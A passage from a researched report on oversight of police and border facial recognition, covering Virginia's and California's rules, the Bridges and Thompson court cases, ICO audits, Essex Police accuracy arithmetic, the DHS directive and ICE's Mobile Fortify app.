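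- The algorithm must have scored at least 98 per cent for true matches across all demographic groups in federal tests.
- Police may not use it to track people live in public places.
- A match cannot by itself justify an arrest or appear as probable cause in an application for a warrant.
- Agencies must keep records of their searches and publish yearly figures.

State law had no such rules before 2021. The 98 per cent threshold is less strict than it sounds, because the tests use fairly good photographs and police often search with poor ones. But Virginia now has a written rule against live tracking, and Britain does not.

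A California law that took effect in 2020 barred police from running facial recognition on body camera footage for three years. The legislature let it lapse in January 2023. Supporters of oversight usually want permission to use a tool to expire, but in California the ban expired, so those who wanted to keep it had to persuade the legislature to renew it.

### The companies that paused

Over four days in June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer, three large technology companies announced limits on facial recognition.

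| Company | June 2020 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition | Signed a £54.7 million contract with the British Home Office in 2023 for a biometrics platform that includes face matching |
| Amazon | Barred police from using its Rekognition software for a year, but let groups that search for missing children continue | Extended the bar indefinitely in 2021; in 2024 the US Justice Department listed an FBI project that used Rekognition |
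| Microsoft | Said it would not sell facial recognition to US police until a national law regulated it | In 2024 forbade US police to use its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition |

Of the three companies, Microsoft has kept closest to its original position. IBM can argue that a platform built for one ministry isn't general-purpose, but that qualifier got little attention in 2020. Amazon banned police use, and most people would count the FBI as police.

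The pauses cannot have reduced police use much, because Microsoft said it had not sold the software to American police departments before, and specialist companies continued to sell it. Similarly, in Glover's example of the weapons scientist, someone else takes the job. The side effects may have mattered more. Amazon had said it hoped its one-year pause would give Congress time to write rules, but Congress had passed none when the year ended. Because the pauses were voluntary, the companies could also narrow them without consulting anyone, as Flock did with its contract terms.

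### Why the comparison is difficult

San Francisco is poor evidence of what a facial recognition ban would do in Detroit or London, because places that ban a technology differ from places that don't. San Francisco's police said they had stopped testing the software in 2017, so the ban took away something they were not using. A force that relies on it daily would resist much harder. Most of the early bans also came from liberal cities, though refusal isn't confined to them. In 2026, besides the cancelled Flock contracts, the council of Livingston Parish in Republican Louisiana voted unanimously to block new plate readers (WBRZ, *Livingston Parish Council unanimously votes to prevent installation of new Flock cameras*, 2026), and San Diego's council voted against its cameras in November (McWhinney, *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams*, 2026).

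Most of the bans also came between 2019 and 2021. *A Framework for Understanding AI-Induced Field Change* (Larsen, 2021) draws on a theory that organisations grow alike partly by copying one another's technologies and practices to gain legitimacy. Larsen studies how AI gains acceptance, but councils can copy a ban in the same way. If they did, the bans were not all independent judgements about facial recognition, and the same would apply to reversals.

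Outside searches also distort comparisons between cities with and without bans. If a researcher counted police searches in each city, a search that a neighbouring force ran for San Francisco would appear in the neighbour's records. The ban would then look more effective than it was, and the neighbour would look keener to search. A fair comparison would need records of who asked for each search, and few departments publish them.

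Reversals give some support to a weaker inevitability claim, that refusals tend not to last. The New Orleans ban lasted 19 months, Virginia's a year and California's three years. In New Orleans at least, rising crime gave officials a reason to reconsider. These bans may have been too short to test Selinger and Hartzog's argument about people getting used to the technology, but police demand seems to have ended them before this could have had much effect.

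Predictive policing has not recovered among city police the way face recognition has, most likely because it is less useful to them. A face search can give a detective a name in a stalled case, and the detective will remember it. A predictive map sends a patrol officer to a street the officer already knew had thefts. Both technologies drew accusations of racial bias, and both had enthusiastic vendors and federal money. If every security tool promoted as the future were bound to be adopted, the two should have fared alike.

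A temporary refusal can still change the conditions under which police later use a tool. When no rule exists, police can start using a tool, and critics have to argue for conditions afterwards. Under Virginia's ban, police needed a new statute, so legislators could demand accuracy tests and public reports in return. Some councils now pause tools to get rules written. In September 2026 New Bedford, Massachusetts, extended a shutdown of its Flock cameras, and Councillor Shane Burgo said he wanted "tangible" regulation rather than a permanent ban (Lennon, 2026, *City Council passes temporary ordinance continuing Flock shutdown*). Police forces can also pause a tool themselves, as Essex Police did in England with live facial recognition. But conditions are not always effective. The New Orleans police accepted reporting rules in return for lifting a ban, and within a year they were receiving alerts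 from cameras outside those rules.

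## Audits and court cases: facial recognition in British policing

Virginia banned police facial recognition and then wrote rules for it. In England and Wales, police started using live facial recognition cameras under their general powers, and judges and regulators have been examining the rules ever since. Their findings are good evidence of whether a force followed its oversight conditions, because they are independent of the force, but they reveal little about why it wanted the cameras. Judges rule on whether the police acted lawfully and data protection auditors check how they handle personal information, and neither task requires establishing a motive.

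### Bridges against South Wales Police

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2025), the data protection regulator, has monitored police facial recognition since 2016. South Wales Police began live trials in 2017. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, walked past the force's active cameras in a Cardiff shopping street that December and encountered them again at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. With Liberty's support, he took the force to court. He lost in the High Court in 2019 but won on three of his five grounds in the Court of Appeal in August 2020.

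The appeal judges held that the force's policies left too much to individual officers, because the policies did not make clear whom officers could put on a watchlist or where they could deploy the cameras. The judges also found the force's impact assessment inadequate, since it wrongly assumed that the cameras did not infringe the right to privacy. The force had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as British equality law requires of public bodies. The judges understood the manufacturer's commercial reasons for keeping details of its training data secret, but held that this secrecy did not excuse the police.

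Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges thought the potential benefits were great and the effect on him slight, and they rejected the idea that a negligible effect on one person gains weight because many others experience it. Glover's example of bandits who each take one bean from every plate directly challenges this reasoning. On the judges' view, scanning more people does not by itself make a police force's cameras disproportionate. Someone who agrees with Glover would want a limit on the total number of people scanned, which would probably have to come from Parliament.

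South Wales Police stopped its live deployments after the judgment and later resumed them with new procedures. By the time the ICO audited the force in 2025, staff had to apply formally before each deployment and assess whether it was necessary and proportionate, and trained officers checked the results. In *The Data Brief*, the barristers' chambers 5 Essex lists comprehensive impact assessments and quick deletion of non-matches among the strengths the ICO found. The National Physical Laboratory's 2023 test of the software had addressed the question of bias.

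The Court of Appeal did not require an Act of Parliament, because police could fix the faults in their own policies. Forces that use live facial recognition have therefore written many of the conditions on its use. Parliament has never passed a law specifically allowing the technology, as the London Assembly member Garbett (2026) objects in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, but the courts have accepted general police powers, data protection law and published policies as a substitute.

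### The Metropolitan Police's policy

The Met adopted its current policy on 11 September 2024, after reviewing its earlier documents. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) of the case that followed, the policy permits live facial recognition in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, in security operations such as those for major events, and where intelligence suggests a particular wanted person will be present. A senior officer must authorise each deployment after a proportionality assessment, which has to consider whether the cameras might deter people from protesting.

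The Met identifies crime hotspots by laying a grid of hexagons over London and scoring each one using three years of crime data, according to William Page of Birmingham Law School on the legal blog Inforrm. Hexagons in the top 25 per cent for their local command unit count as hotspots. Officers also draw on what the policy calls "operational experience".

This measure is relative, so roughly a quarter of the hexagons in every command unit should qualify however safe the area is. If crime halved evenly across London, the cameras could still go to the same places. An officer would have to justify each deployment, but the grid only loosely limits how much of the city the Met can cover.

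### Thompson and Carlo

In February 2024 the Met's software matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers near London Bridge stopped Thompson, asked him to prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, asked the High Court to rule the Met's policy unlawful. Britain's equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, intervened in the case.

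Thompson and Carlo argued that the policy gave officers so much choice over why, where and against whom to use live facial recognition that nobody could foresee how the police would use it. They did not argue that the police lacked the power to use the technology, or that the policy was disproportionate. Under human rights law, a restriction on a right must be "in accordance with the law", which requires clear rules as well as some legal power. The argument about officers' discretion had worked in *Bridges*, which may be why they relied on it.

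Two judges dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. They held that a policy may leave room for discretion if its rules are clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, and that the breadth of a power does not by itself decide whether the policy is lawful. They read "operational experience" as the Met's accumulated knowledge of crime in London, which they called "a far cry" from one officer's hunch. Unlike the South Wales documents of 2017, the Met's policy had criteria for watchlists and locations.

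The judges also gave no weight to large parts of Carlo's statements, because she had written as an advocate, and excluded the claimants' expert reports on how widely the cameras could reach and how well they worked. Both subjects matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to use the cameras, but the court was deciding whether the policy was lawful and said it was not judging the technology's merits.

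Several questions therefore remain open:

- **Necessity.** The claimants did not ask the court whether the Met needs live facial recognition, or whether each type of offence on its watchlists belongs there.
- **Discrimination.** The claimants raised concerns about deployments in areas where many ethnic minority Londoners live, but did not bring a claim under the equality duty that had helped Bridges win.
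- **Practice.** The court accepted that the Met may have used the same watchlist at two locations, although each deployment is supposed to have its own. It treated this as a question about how officers applied the policy, which was outside the case.
- **Fixed cameras.** The judges declined to consider how the policy might apply to permanent installations and called this speculation.

The last omission soon mattered. The Met had already run cameras on lampposts and other street fixtures in Croydon for six months, and in June it announced plans to bring them to the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. More than 470,000 people passed the Croydon cameras, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), so the 173 arrests there came to about one for every 2,700 people. The Met may be able to defend fixed cameras under the same criteria, especially if it moves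 them occasionally, but no court has yet said so.

Thompson said after the ruling that he intended to appeal. An appeal on the same ground would again depend on how clear the policy is, leaving the question of whether the cameras are necessary to another case or to Parliament.

### The Information Commissioner's audits

An ICO audit can examine how a force behaves day to day, which the High Court would not do. The ICO reviews documents such as training records, retention rules and impact assessments, and rates how confident it is that the force complies with data protection law. "High" is the best of its four ratings and "reasonable" comes next.

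| Force | Findings published | Live use | Retrospective use |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Wales and Gwent | August 2025 | High (one rating for all use) | High (one rating for all use) |
| Essex | March 2026 | Reasonable | High |
| Leicestershire | March 2026 | Force does not use it | Reasonable |

In the same month that the ICO praised South Wales and Gwent, the equality commission obtained permission to intervene against the Met. The two regulators were looking at different forces under different laws, so their positions did not conflict. But a regulator's approval can be narrower than it sounds. Computer Weekly reported that the ICO had agreed the scope of its first audit in advance with the two forces. The ICO called the audit a snapshot that did not give other forces "the green light", and said that it examined governance and did not assess the technology in detail.

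The ICO reported on the whole series on 18 August 2026, having planned to do so in spring. Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* that compliance was inconsistent across the five forces audited. The ICO made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part. The recommendations included clearer senior oversight, better training, and proper records of where images came from and who received them. Some concerned legal compliance and others best practice, so 107 is not a count of breaches. A force's acceptance of a recommendation also does not show that it has acted on it.

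The forces complied better on live than on retrospective facial recognition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. The ICO was concerned that police might be searching with images from inappropriate sources or keeping them too long. Leicestershire Police, which began trialling facial recognition in 2015, still needed to document its use of the Police National Database in its facial recognition policy. The problem extends beyond the audited forces. Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, wrote in February that his predecessors had repeatedly raised concerns about how police acquire and keep facial images, and asked for clear rules in statute.

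Retrospective searches may have a weaker record than live facial recognition because they attract less attention. Police set up live cameras in the street beside a van, where campaigners come to watch, while officers run retrospective searches at a desk, and the person pictured may never know. Neither court case was about retrospective searches.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in the national retrospective system in 2024, but the regulator, the ICO, found out only in late November 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO said it was disappointing that nobody had told it earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Before it learned of the bias, it had already given South Wales and Gwent its highest rating for a range of uses that included retrospective searches. That rating may still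 have been a fair judgement of the two forces' paperwork, which can be good even when the algorithm is biased.

A year later the Home Office announced that independent tests had found a replacement algorithm highly accurate and free of bias, and that forces could start using it in 2027, about three years after police chiefs learned of the problem.

### The Met and the regulator

The Met scanned roughly three million faces in 2024–25, going by its own error figures, so its practice matters more than that of most forces. In August 2025 the ICO said it would audit the Met, Essex and Leicestershire. In March 2026 it published audits of Essex and Leicestershire but none of the Met. A month later the High Court upheld the Met's policy but did not examine its practice. The totals the ICO released in August combine five forces, so they cannot be used to assess the Met in particular.

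The ICO can issue enforcement notices, which are legal orders, as well as audit recommendations, which a force can accept in part. In October 2026 it gave the Met a reprimand and an enforcement notice over privacy failings linked to Auror, a platform for reporting retail crime, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak*. The ICO's published work on police facial recognition, however, has relied on audits and guidance.

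The ICO may have found nothing bad enough to justify an order, but its view of the technology may also play a part. In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the ICO wrote that the public must trust facial recognition if it is "to continue to be a mainstay of modern policing". It presents safeguards as a way to keep the tool in use, which is close to an inevitability claim. However, data protection law would still let the ICO stop a deployment it judged unlawful, and a regulator that wants police to cooperate has reason to sound encouraging.

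### Testing the cameras in Essex

Essex Police deployed live facial recognition 77 times up to 26 August 2025 and then paused. The reason became public in March 2026, when the ICO published its audit. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* describes the tests published around the same time.

The force uses software from Corsight. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the software detected 89 per cent of people on the watchlist. It wrongly flagged one passer-by in 5,700 when the list held 18,000 images, and one in 57,000 when it held 1,800.

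Suppose 100,000 people walk past the cameras and 20 of them are on the list. The software should detect about 18 of the 20 (0.89 × 20). With the longer list, it should also flag about 18 people by mistake (100,000 ÷ 5,700), so each alert would have an even chance of being right. With the shorter list, there would be about two false alerts, and roughly nine alerts in ten would be right.

The false alert rate rises in proportion to the length of the list. Multiplying the two figures in each test (5,700 × 18,000 and 57,000 × 1,800) gives the same answer, about one false match in every 103 million comparisons. For this software at this setting:

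expected false alerts = passers-by × images on the list ÷ 103 million

The example assumes that the same 20 people remain on the list after police cut nine-tenths of it. If police cut it at random, only about two of the 20 would remain, so the example alone does not show that police should use shorter lists.

| Watchlist | Listed people who walk past | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
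|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 images | 20 | 18 | 18 | About half |
| 1,800, keeping the 20 who will come | 20 | 18 | 2 | About nine in ten |
| 1,800, cut at random | 2 | 2 | 2 | About half |

A shorter watchlist makes an alert more trustworthy only if police know who is likely to be in the area, so it matters whether the Met reused a watchlist at a second location. A list chosen for one place may work like a random list in another, with false alerts just as frequent and fewer correct ones.

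Actual results may be better or worse than the laboratory's. Essex Police had reported one false alert in more than 383,000 match attempts. If each attempt was one passer-by, the laboratory's rates would produce about seven false alerts with the shorter list and 67 with the longer one. The force may have used stricter settings, smaller lists or a different version of the software.

The detection rate may be much lower. University of Cambridge researchers tested the force's system with paid actors in the first half of 2025, and it recognised only 50.7 per cent of those on the watchlist. At that rate it would detect ten of the 20 people in the example. False matches were again extremely rare. The two tests used different methods, and the force had asked its supplier to update the software between them, so the gap could reflect real improvement or easier test conditions. Estimates of how many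 arrests the cameras will produce should allow for both figures.

The force said it paused because one of two academic studies it had commissioned indicated potential bias in who the software detects. The other found no statistically relevant bias. In the Cambridge results, the system was better at recognising men and Black participants. The laboratory later found detection rates ranging from 86 per cent for white men to 94 per cent for Black men, a difference that was not statistically significant. The concern here was that the system might be more likely to miss a wanted white man than a wanted Black man, whereas critics of facial recognition usually worry that it will flag innocent people from some groups more often.

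Essex Police commissioned the studies to meet its equality duty, which the court in *Bridges* found that South Wales Police had breached. The force stopped using its system after an unfavourable result, although no regulator had ordered it to. In March 2026 it said that it had revised its procedures and was confident that it could resume using the system.

The force did this late, though, after deploying the cameras dozens of times before the pause. The impact assessment it published was also partly based on evidence about another company's software. Big Brother Watch pointed out that Essex had promised to set its threshold at 0.6 or above to treat different groups equally, but that figure came from the laboratory's test of NEC's software, which the Met and South Wales Police use. Similarity scores from different companies' algorithms are not comparable, and Essex ran its own system at a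 threshold of 55, on a different scale.

### The law arrives after the cameras

The Home Office opened its consultation on a new law in December 2025, closed it on 12 February 2026 and promised a response within 12 weeks. It published the response on 4 November, 38 weeks after the consultation closed. In the meantime, the High Court upheld the Met's policy, the Met announced its fixed cameras for the West End, and the ICO found uneven compliance. In June, Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) quoted critics who said police were "rushing ahead" without regulation.

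Greater Manchester, West Yorkshire, Surrey, Sussex and several other forces were also introducing live facial recognition by March 2026. The ICO warned in August that a growing number of forces were adopting the technology with no experience of using it in public places. Webster, who has watched recent deployments, said in his November statement as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner that practice differed between forces.

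The planned Police Reform Bill would apply to police and other public bodies in England and Wales. Under the plan, ministers would write a statutory code of practice, and police would have to use systems that independent testers had checked for bias by age, sex and race. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the Home Office received 1,261 completed online responses and 588 emails, and did not treat them as representative of public opinion.

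The Home Office also plans a law under which police could use facial recognition only when officers believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". Officers could believe this about almost any busy street. If Parliament or the code required a specific reason to expect people on the list to be there, the rule would do much more to reduce false stops, as the Essex arithmetic shows. Webster says details are missing, including how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, and he wants the new body to have audit powers.

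The campaign group StopWatch argues that police repeatedly introduce biometric surveillance and look for legal justification later. The dates support the claim that police introduce the technology first. The claim about justification is less fair to the Met, which had already used the cameras for years but wrote detailed rules in 2024 and successfully defended them.

Gikay (2026), a legal scholar at Brunel University, defends the early use of facial recognition in a response to the consultation, arguing that if the government had followed campaigners' proposals, police could not have gained years of experience, arrested more than 900 wanted people in a single year or commissioned two independent tests for bias. Gikay also compares facial recognition to CCTV, which campaigners once opposed and many people now consider indispensable.

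Some lessons probably did require real deployments. *Bridges* exposed faults that nobody had fixed in advance, as Collingridge would have expected. But police can learn from a small, time-limited trial, and not every force has to run one. Scotland's government intends to establish that police use of live facial recognition is lawful before deployments begin, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026). Scottish police can use the English and Welsh evidence without having scanned anyone. They will also have forgone any arrests the cameras would have produced, so whether waiting was better depends partly on how many of those people officers would have found anyway.

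### Which conditions held

| Condition | Where it comes from | How far police kept it | Who acted on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria for watchlists and locations | *Bridges*, then force policies | The Met has clear written criteria; possible reuse of a watchlist remains unexamined | Bridges, by suing |
| Impact assessment | Data protection law | Comprehensive in South Wales; flawed in Essex | Judges in South Wales; campaigners in Essex |
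| Testing for bias | Equality law, as applied in *Bridges* | Essex tested and paused; police kept using the national search system after learning of its bias | Essex itself; the press and the ICO, late, for the national system |
| Independent audit | The ICO's own programme | Five forces by August 2026 | The ICO, by recommendation |
| Human review | Force policies and national guidance | South Wales and Gwent had trained staff; how well people check is a separate question | Forces themselves |

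A private citizen and a civil liberties group enforced the first of these conditions. This took considerable effort and, counting to the Met's 2024 policy, seven years from when he first walked past the cameras. Such litigation works against published rules but badly against hidden practice, because a claimant has to know that something has happened. An inspectorate with a duty to check police practice would not depend on a claimant finding out, which is the best argument for the body that ministers have promised.

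The audits also offer a rough test of whether belief in inevitability weakens oversight. The same police leaders run live and retrospective facial recognition and presumably expect both to stay, so that belief should have weakened oversight of both about equally. But the forces generally did better on live use, where they had faced a lawsuit, campaigners and published tests. Scrutiny explains this difference more easily than belief does, which suggests that a force can regard a technology as permanent and still follow the rules when somebody is checking. Five forces are too few to settle the point, however, and one of them, Essex, was rated higher on retrospective use.

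## Compliance filings: face recognition and AI at the border

Campaigners, judges and regulators uncovered most of the known lapses in British police facial recognition. American border and immigration agencies also have to report on themselves by publishing lists of the AI they use, stating which safeguards they have completed and answering auditors' recommendations. Agencies want to look compliant, so an official statement that a safeguard is in place is weak evidence that it works. Officials have little reason to invent a gap, so their admission that a safeguard is missing is much stronger evidence.

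Most of these filings come from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and three of its agencies. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) checks people and goods crossing the border. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) finds and deports people in the country unlawfully. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens airline passengers.

### Airport face matching

Face matching at American airports is the best evidence for the legal mandate explanation. In 1996 Congress began passing laws for a system to record when foreigners enter and leave, partly to find people who overstay their visas. Since 2004 the law has required these records to include biometrics, body measurements such as fingerprints or faces.

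The laws led CBP to collect biometrics but still left officials a lot to decide, including which kind to use. In *Facial Recognition Technology* (2022), Rebecca Gambler of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, told a House subcommittee that CBP tested facial recognition, iris scanning and mobile fingerprint readers between 2014 and 2016. Based on those tests, CBP chose facial recognition as the most workable option and the easiest for travellers.

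The mandate did not produce the system quickly, either. CBP could take biometrics from arriving foreigners at every port of entry by December 2006, but in July 2022 it was using facial recognition on departing passengers at only 26 airports.

CBP's Traveler Verification Service uses the airline's passenger list to gather photographs of a flight's passengers from passports, visas and earlier border checks. At the departure gate, it compares each traveller's face with that small gallery, which leaves few chances for a false match. In CBP's 2019 test, the service correctly matched 98 per cent of the travellers photographed and matched fewer than 0.1 per cent to the wrong person.

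The airlines, however, photographed only about 80 per cent of the travellers they should have, although CBP required 97 per cent. The system therefore confirmed the departure of about 78 per cent of them (0.80 × 0.98). Some cameras failed, and some gate staff skipped families and wheelchair users to speed up boarding. CBP removed the requirement instead of meeting it. Officials said that airlines take part voluntarily and that CBP lacks the staff to stand at every gate. So even with a mandate from Congress, the agency let airlines decide how much to use the system.

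CBP forbids its airline partners to keep travellers' photographs or use them for their own business, and it can audit the airlines for compliance. Airlines began using CBP's face recognition system in 2017, but CBP did not audit any of them until March 2020. By May, it had audited only one of its more than 20 airline partners, GAO reported in *Facial Recognition* (2020). CBP officials said audits had not been a priority because partners can't access CBP's databases.

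A 2019 incident had already exposed a weak point outside the databases. A subcontractor testing face matching at a land crossing broke CBP's rules by copying travellers' images to its own network, and somebody then stole data from that network. CBP found no sign that images from the crossing were among the stolen data posted online. Its officials also doubted that an audit would have caught the copying, because the rules already prohibited it, but audits are meant to check whether people follow the rules.

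After GAO's report, CBP wrote an audit plan. It carried out one assessment in the 2020 financial year, five in 2021 and four in 2022, and planned four more for 2023. GAO then marked its recommendation as implemented. At four a year, CBP would need at least five years to assess more than 20 partners once each. CBP also runs the matching service, so its checks on airlines are not independent audits of the programme, although GAO's review was independent.

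GAO's inspectors also found that travellers often could not learn how to refuse. At Las Vegas airport in 2019, one sign said CBP kept citizens' photographs for up to 14 days, while another gave the correct figure of 12 hours. Another gate had used facial recognition for about two months with no sign. CBP has since rewritten and replaced its signs. It carried out four of GAO's five recommendations and avoided the fifth by dropping the photograph requirement. Follow-up checks by an outside auditor seem to have made a difference.

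Until 26 December 2025, DHS could require biometrics from departing foreigners only in pilot programs at land crossings and at up to 15 airports or seaports. A rule that took effect that day removed these limits. It also covers foreigners under 14 and over 79, who were previously exempt, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP issues final rule to collect biometric information from noncitizens*. US citizens can still decline to be photographed.

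CBP had already piloted exit checks at 57 airports by then, as Alms (2025) reported for Nextgov/FCW. This doesn't prove that CBP broke the earlier regulations, since the cap applied to pilots that required foreigners to give biometrics. But the rules came after the practice was established, much as is happening in England.

The entry-exit mandate does not explain why TSA uses facial recognition at airport checkpoints, where many passengers are on domestic flights and the entry-exit laws do not apply. Nor does it explain why immigration agents now use CBP's matching service to identify people on the street.

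### The 2023 directive

In September 2023 DHS wrote conditions on facial recognition for all its agencies, in Directive 026-11. Alejandro Mayorkas, then the homeland security secretary, said the department must "keep pace with this rapidly evolving technology". Mark Rowley made a similar argument in London against waiting for legislation, but Mayorkas attached new conditions to the technology at the same time. DHS (2023) summarised the main ones:

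- **Testing.** The department must test every use for unintended bias and keep testing it periodically.
- **Opting out.** US citizens may refuse facial recognition for specific uses outside law enforcement.
- **Human review.** A match may not be the sole basis for any law enforcement or civil enforcement action.
- **Approval.** The department's privacy, civil rights and technology offices must review every new use.

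The law firm Perkins Coie also lists limits on sharing the data and a ban on using the technology for "wide-scale monitoring".

DHS met some of these conditions but not others. In January 2025 it published a report that the directive required, with performance reviews of eight important uses, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems*. The directive also required the department's chief privacy officer to review TSA's compliance, but that review never happened, according to *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA's Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025) by EPIC, an American privacy group. PCLOB is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog.

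The directive was still on the department's website on 14 February 2025, less than four weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, but disappeared shortly afterwards. Its page is now labelled "archived content", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website*.

DHS called this routine website maintenance. A spokesperson said such removals "do not represent a change in policy", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy* (2025). But while staff at the oversight board, PCLOB, were preparing *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by TSA* (2025), the department would not confirm that the directive still applied. The staff recommended that DHS restore and publicly affirm the directive, or issue something similar. Illinois and Chicago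 have since sued the department, alleging that it rescinded the directive on or before 14 February.

The directive's legal status is therefore unclear. Taking a document off a website does not repeal it, and the department's statement implies that the rules are unchanged. But if DHS wanted its officers to follow the rules, it could easily say so. If DHS has rescinded the directive, it has abandoned the conditions while continuing to use the technology. If the directive is still in force, DHS has to explain how its newer tools comply.

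Inevitability claims do not explain this reversal well, because the officials who wrote the conditions and those who removed them both expected the department to keep using facial recognition. The government had changed in between, and the new one wanted many more deportations. This political priority is a different explanation from the five rivals considered so far (legal mandate, money, workload, vendor marketing and measured benefit). The reversal was also easy because a department can withdraw its own directive on its own, whereas Virginia's police would need the legislature to remove their conditions.

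One of the conditions may survive in constitutional law. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested and jailed for cheque fraud after a face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The police department's policy already treated matches only as leads, and Osorio alleges that the detective did not verify his identity properly.

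This early ruling by one trial judge concerns a local detective, so it does not settle what immigration agents may do. If other courts agree, though, federal agents could not make an arrest on a match alone, whatever happened to the directive. The Constitution is much less likely to require bias tests or a review by the privacy office.

### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that CBP developed and ICE agents use to identify people they meet. An agent photographs someone's face, and the app sends the picture to the Traveler Verification Service, which the airport gates also use. If there is no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints and search DHS's main biometric database. According to the department's filings, the app was first used in May 2025. By February 2026 agents had used it about 100,000 times, according to a WIRED report that the Immigration Policy Tracking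 Project summarises.

The app and the airport gates share a matching service, but the rules are very different.

| | Airport departure gates | Mobile Fortify |
|---|---|---|
| Who is photographed | Passengers on the flight | Anyone an agent encounters |
| Images searched | Passengers on the flight | More than 200 million images in federal databases |
| Can US citizens refuse? | Yes | No |
| How long DHS keeps citizens' photographs | Up to 12 hours | 15 years |

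The details about the app come from an internal privacy document that the news site 404 Media obtained and described in *You Can't Refuse to Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*. The document is a privacy threshold analysis, a preliminary review that DHS uses to decide whether a system needs a full, public privacy impact assessment. The review can also trigger a public notice under the Privacy Act, according to Biometric Update's *ICE's use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight*. CBP had published a full assessment of the airport service.

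The airport's accuracy figures are a poor guide to the app's because the app searches a much larger database. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) puts the collection at more than 1.2 billion face images, several times the figure in the privacy document. At the rate found for the Essex Police software, about one false match in every 103 million comparisons, a single search of 200 million images would produce about two wrong matches, and a search of 1.2 billion would produce about 12. Mobile Fortify uses different software, and its operators can set a stricter threshold, so these numbers only illustrate why a system that works well on one planeload of passengers could be less reliable when it searches most of a country's population.

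In at least one documented case, the app gave two different names for the same detained woman, and both were wrong. 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports that a CBP official testified to the two results. This is little evidence of how often the app is wrong, but it matters for how agents should treat a result. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, says ICE officials told him that a match is a "definitive determination" of someone's immigration status, even over a birth certificate. If agents follow that advice, they act on the match alone in the cases where it matters most, which the 2023 directive forbade.

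The app can also help the person stopped. Illinois and Chicago describe in their lawsuit how agents stopped two teenagers on bicycles near a high school. One said he was 16 and a citizen but wasn't carrying identification, and an agent asked a colleague, "Can you do facial?" A correct match could have confirmed his citizenship and ended the stop. But he could not refuse, and under the privacy document's rules, the department would keep his photograph until he was about 31.

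Outsiders learned most of this from leaks. When 404 Media asked about the app in October 2025, DHS replied that it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods". Nine Democratic senators had asked ICE to stop using the app and explain its legal basis. In a later letter, published by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, the senators complained that ICE had missed their October deadline without replying.

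Three months after declining to confirm the app's existence, DHS listed it in its annual inventory of AI uses. By then, agents had been using it for eight months. ICE labelled the app high-impact, the government's category for AI with serious effects on rights or safety, but reported that it had not finished the impact assessment or identified the app's potential effects. It also reported having no completed procedure for monitoring harm, no fail-safe and no way for people to appeal against a wrong result (FedScoop, *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*, 2026).

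The app has meanwhile reached local police. Under 287(g) agreements, local officers can carry out some immigration enforcement. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) describes a DHS document with plans to give these officers the agents' technology. More than 1,000 state and local agencies with these agreements could eventually receive it. It is unclear whether anyone could audit their searches or contest a wrong match. A city's officers may therefore have a federal app even if its council refuses to buy facial recognition, much as San Francisco's police could ask other forces to run searches.

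### The high-impact rule and its deadline

The unfinished safeguards had a deadline under an April 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, on how federal agencies may use AI. The memo kept much of an earlier Biden administration memo. It treats a use as high-impact when the AI's output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, and it presumes that many law enforcement and biometric uses qualify. For each high-impact use, an agency must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it for harm, train its staff, provide a fail-safe, and offer people a way to appeal and give feedback.

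Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply, and OMB told them to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not. The default is to stop using the tool, which is the opposite of treating its use as inevitable. An agency can request a waiver for a particular system, but its chief AI officer must determine that following the rule would create "an unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, and the agency must make the waiver public.

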